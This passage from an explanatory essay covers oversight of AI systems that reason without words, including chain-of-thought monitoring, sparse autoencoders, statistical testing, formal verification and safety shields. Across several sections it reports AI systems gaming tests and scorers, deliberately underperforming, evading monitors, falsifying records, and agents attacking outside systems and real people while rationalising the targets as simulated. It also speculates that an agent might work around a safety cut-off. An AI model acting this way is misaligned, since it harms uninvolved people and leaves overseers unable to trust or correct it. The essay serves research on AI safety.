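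*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, worked out much of the mechanism. The researchers could read the plan directly, without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them stored parts of planned paths. A high number in a "right" channel, for instance, meant that a box on that square would go right. Other parts of the network extended these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hit an obstacle, a negative value spread back along it and erased the last few steps, which let another route emerge. Where paths conflicted, the stronger one suppressed the weaker. This mechanism is closer to a search than what the 2024 study had found.

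To test this account, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

Planning therefore doesn't require language, or even a component designed for planning. But Sokoban, like AlphaZero's board games, has fixed rules and no hidden information. It also has no opponent, so these experiments did not test planning against people.

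### Behaving differently under test

In the 2000s and earlier, researchers who evolved computer programs often swapped stories of programs that got round their tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected first-hand accounts of these cases. One involved digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Charles Ofria was studying how such organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

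Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

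No organism knew that it was being tested, so this was not deliberate deception. Mutation produced many variants, and the test removed those that replicated quickly during it. Some of the survivors replicated quickly everywhere else. This selection effect needs only a detectable difference between test and normal conditions, and a process that repeatedly keeps whatever passes. In another of the collected stories, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the test gave it and its competitors perfect scores.

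Developers of a grid controller could create the same effect by accident. Suppose they train hundreds of versions and keep those that act cautiously in a simulator whose sensor readings are cleaner than real ones. A version that is cautious only when readings are clean will pass every time, no matter how many rounds of testing they run in that simulator.

Intentional deception would require the system to represent that it was being tested, predict that failing would lead to changes, and behave well for that reason. Such a system might also pass a kind of test that no earlier version had faced, whereas Ofria's organisms could adapt to a new test only after mutation had produced a variant that happened to pass it. Matching the test to normal conditions does much to reduce a selection effect, though Ofria still needed to monitor the organisms in normal use. But a system that intended to deceive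 might keep looking for differences that the testers had missed.

If Goldstein is right that trading programs "do not know the difference between" a laboratory and a real market, tests of them should be more trustworthy than experiments on people, who may behave differently in the two settings.

The simple Q-learning programs in Goldstein's research plausibly wouldn't behave differently under test, because they will take the same action in a simulation and in a market if both present the same situation. But the digital organisms did behave differently under test, even though they had no awareness of being tested. A larger trading network that reads thousands of real orders could respond to statistical differences between real and simulated orders without having any concept of an experiment.

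A system that doesn't detect that it is being tested is unlikely to conceal its behavior deliberately, but the test may still differ from real conditions. Even a system that responds only to the immediate situation may meet market situations that the simulation left out, just as the CoinRun network met a situation absent from its training when the coin was moved. Without data on which traders use which algorithms, researchers also can't easily compare a program's behavior in simulation with its behavior in the market.

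### What resisting correction would take

To resist correction on purpose, a system would have to know that people can change it or switch it off, predict that this would interfere with its goal, and have a way to stop them. The Sokoban network, like a chess engine, meets none of these conditions, because it observes only the board and can choose only among four moves.

The way such systems learn also makes them less likely to resist being switched off. If developers switch a game-playing network off only between games, it never loses points as a result, so training does not favour avoiding shutdown. Even a controller that had learned to mask the warning pattern that makes engineers take over would have learned only about that trigger, and would probably have no response if the engineers used another method, such as cutting the power to its computer.

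Today's systems without language also have few other options once somebody notices a problem. Ngo's argument that extortion or manipulation takes broad knowledge applies here, since a controller trained on line loads has had no chance to learn how people investigate a fault. It cannot rent another computer or copy itself to one unless its operators have given it a way to do so. A well-connected controller with a wrong goal could still cause an accident above the legal threshold for a catastrophe before anyone intervened. The experiments with mazes, puzzles and digital organisms are not evidence that such a system could cause a global catastrophe by escaping human control.

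### General agents that learn from experience

Some prominent researchers want to build systems that have much broader abilities and depend less on human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond human knowledge in many important fields. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

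Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind were superhuman at many games but never moved from simulation to real problems. Most real problems lack the precise rules and single clear reward of a game. Their proposed agents would learn continuously over months or years and act through sensors, software and laboratory equipment. Rewards would come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or a material's strength, instead of a person's opinion of the agent's answer.

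The agents Silver and Sutton describe could reason without words. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to discover more efficient ones. They also propose giving agents a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions, including the reward. A health assistant's world model might predict how a recommendation would affect someone's sleep and what that person would say next. MuZero, a game-playing system from 2019, already plans with a learned world model.

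The last example shows that Silver and Sutton's agents would not necessarily lack language. They could talk to users and might use a language model for part of their planning. They would fall outside this category of system, but nobody could read their reasoning, which is one of the category's main difficulties.

Both researchers have since started companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* (Kahn, 2026), it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and by September it had recruited four of Silver's former colleagues from Google DeepMind. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has chosen Google Cloud for its computing power. NVIDIA is helping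 it design infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning.

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a planned system that would learn without first imitating people or training on existing data. They think it could rediscover language for itself. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their reasoning that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world. These announcements describe ambitions, money and staff, and are not evidence that the approach will work.

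Success would remove several of the limits that make today's systems without language unlikely to escape control. An agent that learned for years in the real world could acquire broad knowledge without reading. If people regularly interrupted its work, an accurate world model would have to predict those interruptions, and the agent could then plan around them. Access to software and laboratory equipment would also give it far more ways to act than a maze or a power grid does.

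Silver and Sutton themselves warn that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene and that such agents might be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that people were unhappy and change its behaviour, and users' feedback could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow AI self-improvement.

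The essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees that powerful future AI may consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them obey people or care about human welfare. The sceptical view seems stronger to me. Correcting a reward through feedback works only while the feedback is honest and the agent can't gain by influencing it. Silver and Sutton also count it as a benefit that an agent could learn to work around broken hardware, but an agent that learned to restore its reward after an interruption might treat a safety cut-off as another fault to work around.

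## Oversight methods that depend on words

People cannot read the reasoning of today's grid controllers and protein models, and could not read that of the agents Silver and Sutton want to build. Most methods for overseeing advanced AI assume a system that people can instruct, question or read. Developers and researchers use or study six such methods for language models. Each has some equivalent for a system without language, but it is usually much weaker.

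### Instructing and questioning a model

Testers check a language model for dangerous abilities by giving it written tasks and scoring its answers. If the model does badly even when testers try to get its best performance, its developer can argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, notes that language model developers have mostly relied on this argument. The argument is weaker if a model can fail on purpose, which researchers have trained and prompted language models to do. Testers can also run a system that has no language ability on test inputs and measure its outputs, and such a system is less likely to fail deliberately. But its outputs aren't written answers, so testers need another way to judge them, which for a biological design tool could mean making something dangerous.

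In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests and reward it for declining them. The model then declines many requests it didn't see in training as well, because their wording reveals a similar purpose. Protein models and grid controllers don't receive requests in words, so they can't learn to refuse this way. Developers can still block particular inputs or commands, but they must specify these in advance as sequences or voltages.

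Some developers also write principles for a model's behaviour and train the model to apply them, including in situations the text doesn't mention. An engineer could tell a language model never to risk a blackout to save fuel. The nearest equivalent for a controller is its reward formula and any fixed limits. But a weighted formula like RL2Grid's allows that kind of trade-off.

Investigators can ask a language model what it would do in some situation, and why. Engineers can test what a controller would do by giving it invented readings, such as a line at 104% of its capacity, and recording its command. To find out why it chose that command, they have to change one reading at a time and see when the command changes.

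Debate is a method, still at the research stage, in which two models defend opposite answers before a judge who may know less than either. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's mistakes. Two weather models can produce different forecasts, but neither can point out the flaw in the other's. Two language models could debate whether a grid controller's command was safe, but they would have to argue from the same measurements as any other outsider.

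### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. A monitor, usually another language model, reads this text and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the model's action or investigate.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. The first is that models need it to solve hard problems. In a transformer, information passes through a fixed number of layers, and later layers cannot send results back to earlier ones except through the text. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. Because the models learned from human writing, people can usually understand what they write.

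The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. Developers mostly reward the final answer and ignore the text before it, so training does little to remove signs of misbehavior from that text.

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers may not always be able to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. If developers start rewarding reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. More training on final answers alone could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, and new network designs could let models reason without text. Some harmful actions may also take too little reasoning to leave any trace in the text.

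### Five conditions for monitoring

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that must hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and proposes a measure for each.

| Condition | How it can fail | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in internal numbers instead | Outside experts' access to the text and to details of the model's design |
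| People can read the text | The wording becomes compressed or strange | A readability score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the real computation | The model justifies an answer it had already reached, or hides information in its choice of words | A set of tests, each aimed at a different failure |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, or the reasoning misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
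| Reading the text works better than watching actions alone | The text adds too little | The difference in detection with and without the text |

A system without language fails the first condition. A grid controller, for example, writes nothing before it sends a command. Schulz makes the same point about AlphaZero. A better monitor can't help, because the other four conditions all concern a text that doesn't exist. A model that builds a protein one amino acid at a time does read its own output, but that output is the protein itself, with no notes about it.

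A system can fail the first condition and still reason. The Sokoban network, for example, planned many moves ahead and represented its plans only as numbers.

The fifth condition can be used to measure how much the missing text would have helped overseers. Overseers of a grid controller can only watch its actions, so they lose any advantage the text would have given them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published comparisons of monitors with and without access to a model's reasoning, but their tests differ too much to give a single figure.

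Language models' advantage here may be shrinking. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scored the reasoning of five models on hard problems they had answered correctly. The scores measured how easily a person could follow the text and how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. All five models scored above 95% on both.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models and could complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which the models were told to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. According to Gizmodo, telling Astra about a monitor could make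 it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

### Reasoning in numbers

Some experimental language models take in questions and give answers in words but do the intermediate steps in numbers. In this method, called latent reasoning, the network feeds its internal state back into itself without first turning it into text, which saves computing time. These models fall between chatbots that write out their reasoning and controllers that use no words.

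*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much harder latent reasoning makes a model to monitor. It compared four versions of a small language model with about a billion parameters. One answered immediately, one reasoned in words, and two used latent reasoning, one with a method called CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. The models answered school maths problems and common-sense questions, with or without a hint from the user suggesting the correct answer.

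The researchers wanted monitors to detect when a model had relied on the hint, which they defined as follows:

reliance = 1 if the answer with the hint matches the hint and differs from the answer without it; otherwise 0

The monitors saw only the run with the hint, so they had to work out whether the model would have answered differently without it. The researchers used correct hints because reliance on a wrong hint would usually have been obvious from the answer. Some versions initially made little use of hints, so the researchers trained all four to rely on them to varying degrees.

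One kind of monitor was a language model that read the answer or the reasoning. If the reasoning was latent, it was first roughly translated into text. Another kind was a probe, which read the network's internal activity as it produced the answer. The table gives their scores on question sets they had not been trained on. The score is the probability that a monitor rates a random case of reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

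| How the model reasoned | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| In words | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Latent reasoning did not always make a model harder to monitor, and the task and the type of monitor mattered more. In maths, written reasoning helped with monitoring because it often contradicted the answer when the model relied on a hint. When the model used the hint, its answer disagreed with the last step of its own calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it did not. For common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer, the figures were 26% and 7%. Translations of latent reasoning often contained numbers from the maths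 calculation, but were mostly unreadable for common-sense questions.

The version with no intermediate steps is the closest to a system without language, and the probe worked well on it. But the researchers had trained the probe on labelled examples, which they could produce by running each question with and without the hint. A utility would need known examples of a fault before it could train a probe to find that fault in a grid controller. The SIM-CoT probe also did little better than guessing on the new common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one small base model, with a behaviour they had deliberately taught it, so the results may not apply to much larger systems.

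### What words add after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. They studied about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

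Investigators learned the agents' motive from their words, and could easily have got it wrong from the break-in alone. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

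The reasoning also helped investigators check other evidence. About 7% of the agents' records contained actions the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests, and in at least one case the agent's reasoning discussed the result. The agents showed no interest in altering the reasoning. The investigation was still difficult: Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to read the records, found errors in its work, and had no access to the main model involved.

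Investigators can also search written records for incidents similar to those already known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records, which followed the company's discovery of four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found no other cases as serious.

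After an accident involving a learned grid controller, investigators would have sensor readings, commands and perhaps a copy of the network. With a copy, they could replay the accident repeatedly, which Wijk and colleagues couldn't do with the main model in their case. But the investigators would have no written account of the controller's goals, just as Anand and colleagues had none from their Q-learning investors.

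### When words and actions disagree

In another incident in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the most serious attempt caused no harm. During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated.

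In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested in this way frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people, so interviewing them would have been falsely reassuring.

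Reading the chain of thought would have helped only partly. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. When asked, Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the target was simulated, and the researchers found no equally bad arguments that it was real. They call this "motivated reasoning". A monitor that accepts such arguments may let an attack through. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

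Newer Anthropic models behaved better in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the newer models also more often identified the scenarios as possible tests of their behaviour, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. They knew this mainly from what the models had written. A controller without language that behaved differently in a simulator would leave no such written evidence.

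### How much is lost

A model's words can mislead even when the model isn't trying to justify or hide anything. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three language models with rewards that conflicted with their instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long, even though their reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward.

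Yan and Hewitt then gave another language model a sample of outputs and their rewards and had it describe what the reward seemed to favour. Adding this description to the prompts during training made the reasoning more honest and improved monitoring by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The useful information came from comparing behaviour with rewards, and developers can make the same comparison for a grid controller.

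A system's words are therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and losing them removes less reassurance than it might seem. They are more valuable as evidence that something is wrong. A chain of thought can reveal a motive that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe detects the kind of fault it was trained to find. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify a model's account of itself, but that reading its reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident.

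The lack of written reasoning also matters more for some systems than others. A cooling controller chooses among a limited number of settings, and engineers can test it on any readings they like, so a written explanation would add fairly little. A trading program that responds to thousands of orders could have many more reasons for an action. The lack would matter most for agents that learned for years and pursued broad goals, because investigators would have far more explanations to test and no written reasoning to suggest where to start.

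## Oversight methods that need no words

People can examine the internal activity of a system that produces no text, and they can test its behaviour. Engineers can sometimes also prove limits on its outputs, or put a separate safety check between the system and the equipment it controls. These methods also work on language models, but overseers of a grid controller or a protein model have almost no others.

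### Splitting network activity into features

The probes that revealed the Sokoban network's plans could detect only what researchers had trained them to find. To find concepts without specifying them in advance, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the first network's activity into many candidate concepts, called features.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, describe the calculation as:

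x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of neuron values for one piece of the input, such as one amino acid. Each d is a feature's fixed pattern across the neurons, each f is the strength of that feature in that piece, and b is a constant. An autoencoder may have 32 times as many features as neurons, but training penalises using many at once, so most of the f values are zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what they have in common.

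Simon and Zou applied this method to a small version of ESM-2, a protein model. They split the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features and compared these with Swiss-Prot, a database that labels the parts of known proteins. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched a labelled concept, such as a binding site, while at most 46 neurons did. When they shuffled the model's weights and repeated the process, no features matched these concepts, so the matches depend on what the model had learned. One feature also revealed a missing label in Swiss-Prot. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the same label, and a second database confirmed that the remaining protein should have it too.

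Genome models contain similar features. Evo 2's developers report in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model represents prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that in 42 of 55 tests based on labels for the human genome, Evo 2's features were easier to interpret than its raw activity.

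*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) separately tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. In some genomes the feature activated cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 on average, while an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.680. Overseers who already know what they want to detect may therefore do better to train a classifier for it.

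Finding a feature does not prove that the model uses it. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) tested this on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, by changing the strength of a feature that tracked tropical cyclones. Amplifying the feature made the predicted storms stronger, and reducing it made them weaker, so the feature did affect the forecast. They also found features that followed sea ice extent, which is not one of GraphCast's inputs, but they showed only a correlation for these.

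### Features without a name

Overseers have to know what a feature represents before they can judge whether it is dangerous. Concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot account for less than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found in ESM-2. The researchers had the language model Claude write descriptions of 1,200 features, then use each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual strengths was 0.72. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) covers a larger protein model, for which GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features.

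Each of those descriptions is a hypothesis that may fit ordinary proteins but be wrong about the unfamiliar ones that matter most for safety. It also has to use existing human concepts, which may not cover what the model has learned.

Outside biology, even the standard for a good description is unclear. MacMillan and Ouellette observe that scientists disagree about what counts as a distinct concept in a physical system such as the atmosphere. Some of GraphCast's features followed the model's calculation grid rather than anything in the weather. *SAE-RNA* (2025), a study of RNA models, warns that feature activations in long sequences are hard to distinguish from noise.

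Features with an obvious meaning can also be misleading. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on it. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, three of the types recovered only 7–9% of the known features and the best recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed the data fairly well. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a grid controller's response to a fault that happens once in ten years would be a rare feature.

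Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders fixed at random values. These autoencoders did almost as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. Their features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained versions. Simon and Zou's control does not rule out this problem for proteins, because they randomised the protein model and not the autoencoder.

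Researchers have done less of this work on learned controllers. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) recommend applying such methods to groups of interacting systems, but caution that researchers have no true explanations to check the results against.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a concept that has no name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess-playing version of AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

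To find a concept, the researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along the line of play it chose with its activity along inferior lines. They searched for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that:

v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(inferior line)

Here z is the list of neuron values, and a concept is any pattern of activity that distinguishes the moves AlphaZero prefers. The method produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered twice. They first trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then played more like AlphaZero in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts added too little to what human games already contained, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

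The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages imply only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study had no control group, so the gains may partly reflect the grandmasters getting used to the puzzles or to AlphaZero's style. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, describes it as preliminary and a proof of concept.

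The study still suggests that human experts can learn some of a network's knowledge. It is less encouraging as a method of oversight, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, and a dangerous concept might be among the many they discarded. Teaching people the concepts also required some of the best chess players in history, and there is no comparable group for controlling a power grid.

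Other chess research suggests that the gap is widest in a network's deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

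### How many tests are enough

Engineers can also test a system's behaviour without understanding its internals. Suppose a controller has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, we need the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

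n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. So 300 trials without a failure show that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

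A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so it would need more than 28 years to make three million. Those decisions are also not independent, because one bad command affects the readings that follow, so a whole simulated month is a more reasonable trial than a single decision. But 100 simulated months without a collapse are only enough to conclude that the monthly risk is probably below 3%. At a monthly risk of 3%, the grid would still collapse about once every three years.

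In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States. Strictly speaking, engineers would have to restart the count whenever they retrained the network, because the earlier miles were driven by a different policy.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials represent the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose that a fraction q of real situations never appears in the tests. The system might fail in all of them, so the most we can conclude is:

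failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

If n is three million and q is one in 1,000, the limit is about one in 1,000, a thousand times weaker than the tests seemed to show. Further tests of the same kind would barely change the limit.

This kind of distribution shift is common. The weather networks trained without any strong tropical storms performed normally on standard tests. Lindsey and colleagues found that genome models falsely reported viral DNA two to ten times more often when scanning whole bacterial genomes than in controlled tests on short fragments.

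Testers can create rare conditions on purpose by disconnecting lines, corrupting sensor readings or training a second program to search for failures. This finds faults much faster than waiting for them to occur at random. But if the search finds nothing, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the search did not pick cases at random. Engineers would need to know how often each condition occurs in reality to turn the results into a failure rate, and for an unprecedented event they can only guess.

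### Proving limits on outputs

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set, including rare inputs and ones nobody would think to test. Tests check only individual inputs.

A very small network shows how this works and why it is difficult. Let it take two readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and compute:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

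h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

Neither h₁ nor h₂ can exceed 1, so a quick calculation proves that the output cannot exceed 2. That limit is correct but too loose, because h₁ and h₂ can never both be above zero. We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by checking separately the cases where x₁ is larger and where x₂ is larger.

Exact verification splits cases this way throughout a network. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification software therefore has to rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

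The first well-known success involved networks with 300 neurons each, built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes, but then needed evidence that the networks had not introduced dangerous errors.

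In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verification method they tested on these networks. They proved that dozens of the networks would never advise that the way was clear when another aircraft was nearby, straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs that made a network violate another property they checked, and a few checks ran out of time.

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. The leading ones, such as α,β-CROWN, run on graphics processors and can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. But proofs about large networks typically cover only tiny changes to one image, such as altering the brightness of each pixel by about 1%. The ACAS Xu proofs covered wide ranges of inputs, which was feasible partly because each network had only five inputs. This kind of proof is therefore realistic for a small controller that takes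 in only a few readings. GraphCast takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and has 36.7 million parameters, and Evo 2 has about a thousand times as many. Current tools are far from being able to prove anything useful about all the inputs such models might receive.

Faster software would not help engineers decide what to prove. They could write a precise collision-avoidance requirement because it depends on distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write a formula for "this protein is harmless" or "this forecast will turn out to be right".

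A proof about a network also does not cover errors elsewhere in the system. The network may give correct advice for the position it receives, but a faulty sensor may have reported the wrong position. To prove that a controller will never cause a blackout, engineers would have to analyse it together with a mathematical model of the grid over many steps, and the proof would be only as reliable as the grid model.

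### Blocking unsafe commands

Engineers may not need to prove anything about a large network if a simpler component can stop its unsafe commands. A shield does this in three steps:

1. **Check.** The controller proposes a command, and the shield predicts what it would do.
2. **Veto.** If the predicted result breaks a safety limit, the shield blocks the command.
3. **Fallback.** The shield sends a safer command in its place.

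In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on simulated power grids from Grid2Op. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead and vetoes a command if:

largest predicted line load ÷ that line's capacity > 1

Malik tested a version with a threshold of 0.98, which leaves a small margin. Malik's general design replaces a vetoed command with the most similar safe one, but the appendix describes a simpler fallback of doing nothing.

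Malik compared plain learned policies, shielded policies, and a two-level design called the shielded hierarchy. In the hierarchy, a learned policy chooses from a short list of preselected grid actions, and the shield checks its choice. The hardest test disconnected a line on a grid with 14 substations. The table gives each method's averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps. A peak load above 1 means a line exceeded its capacity.

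| Method | Steps survived | Peak line load | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learned policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Shielded hierarchy | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

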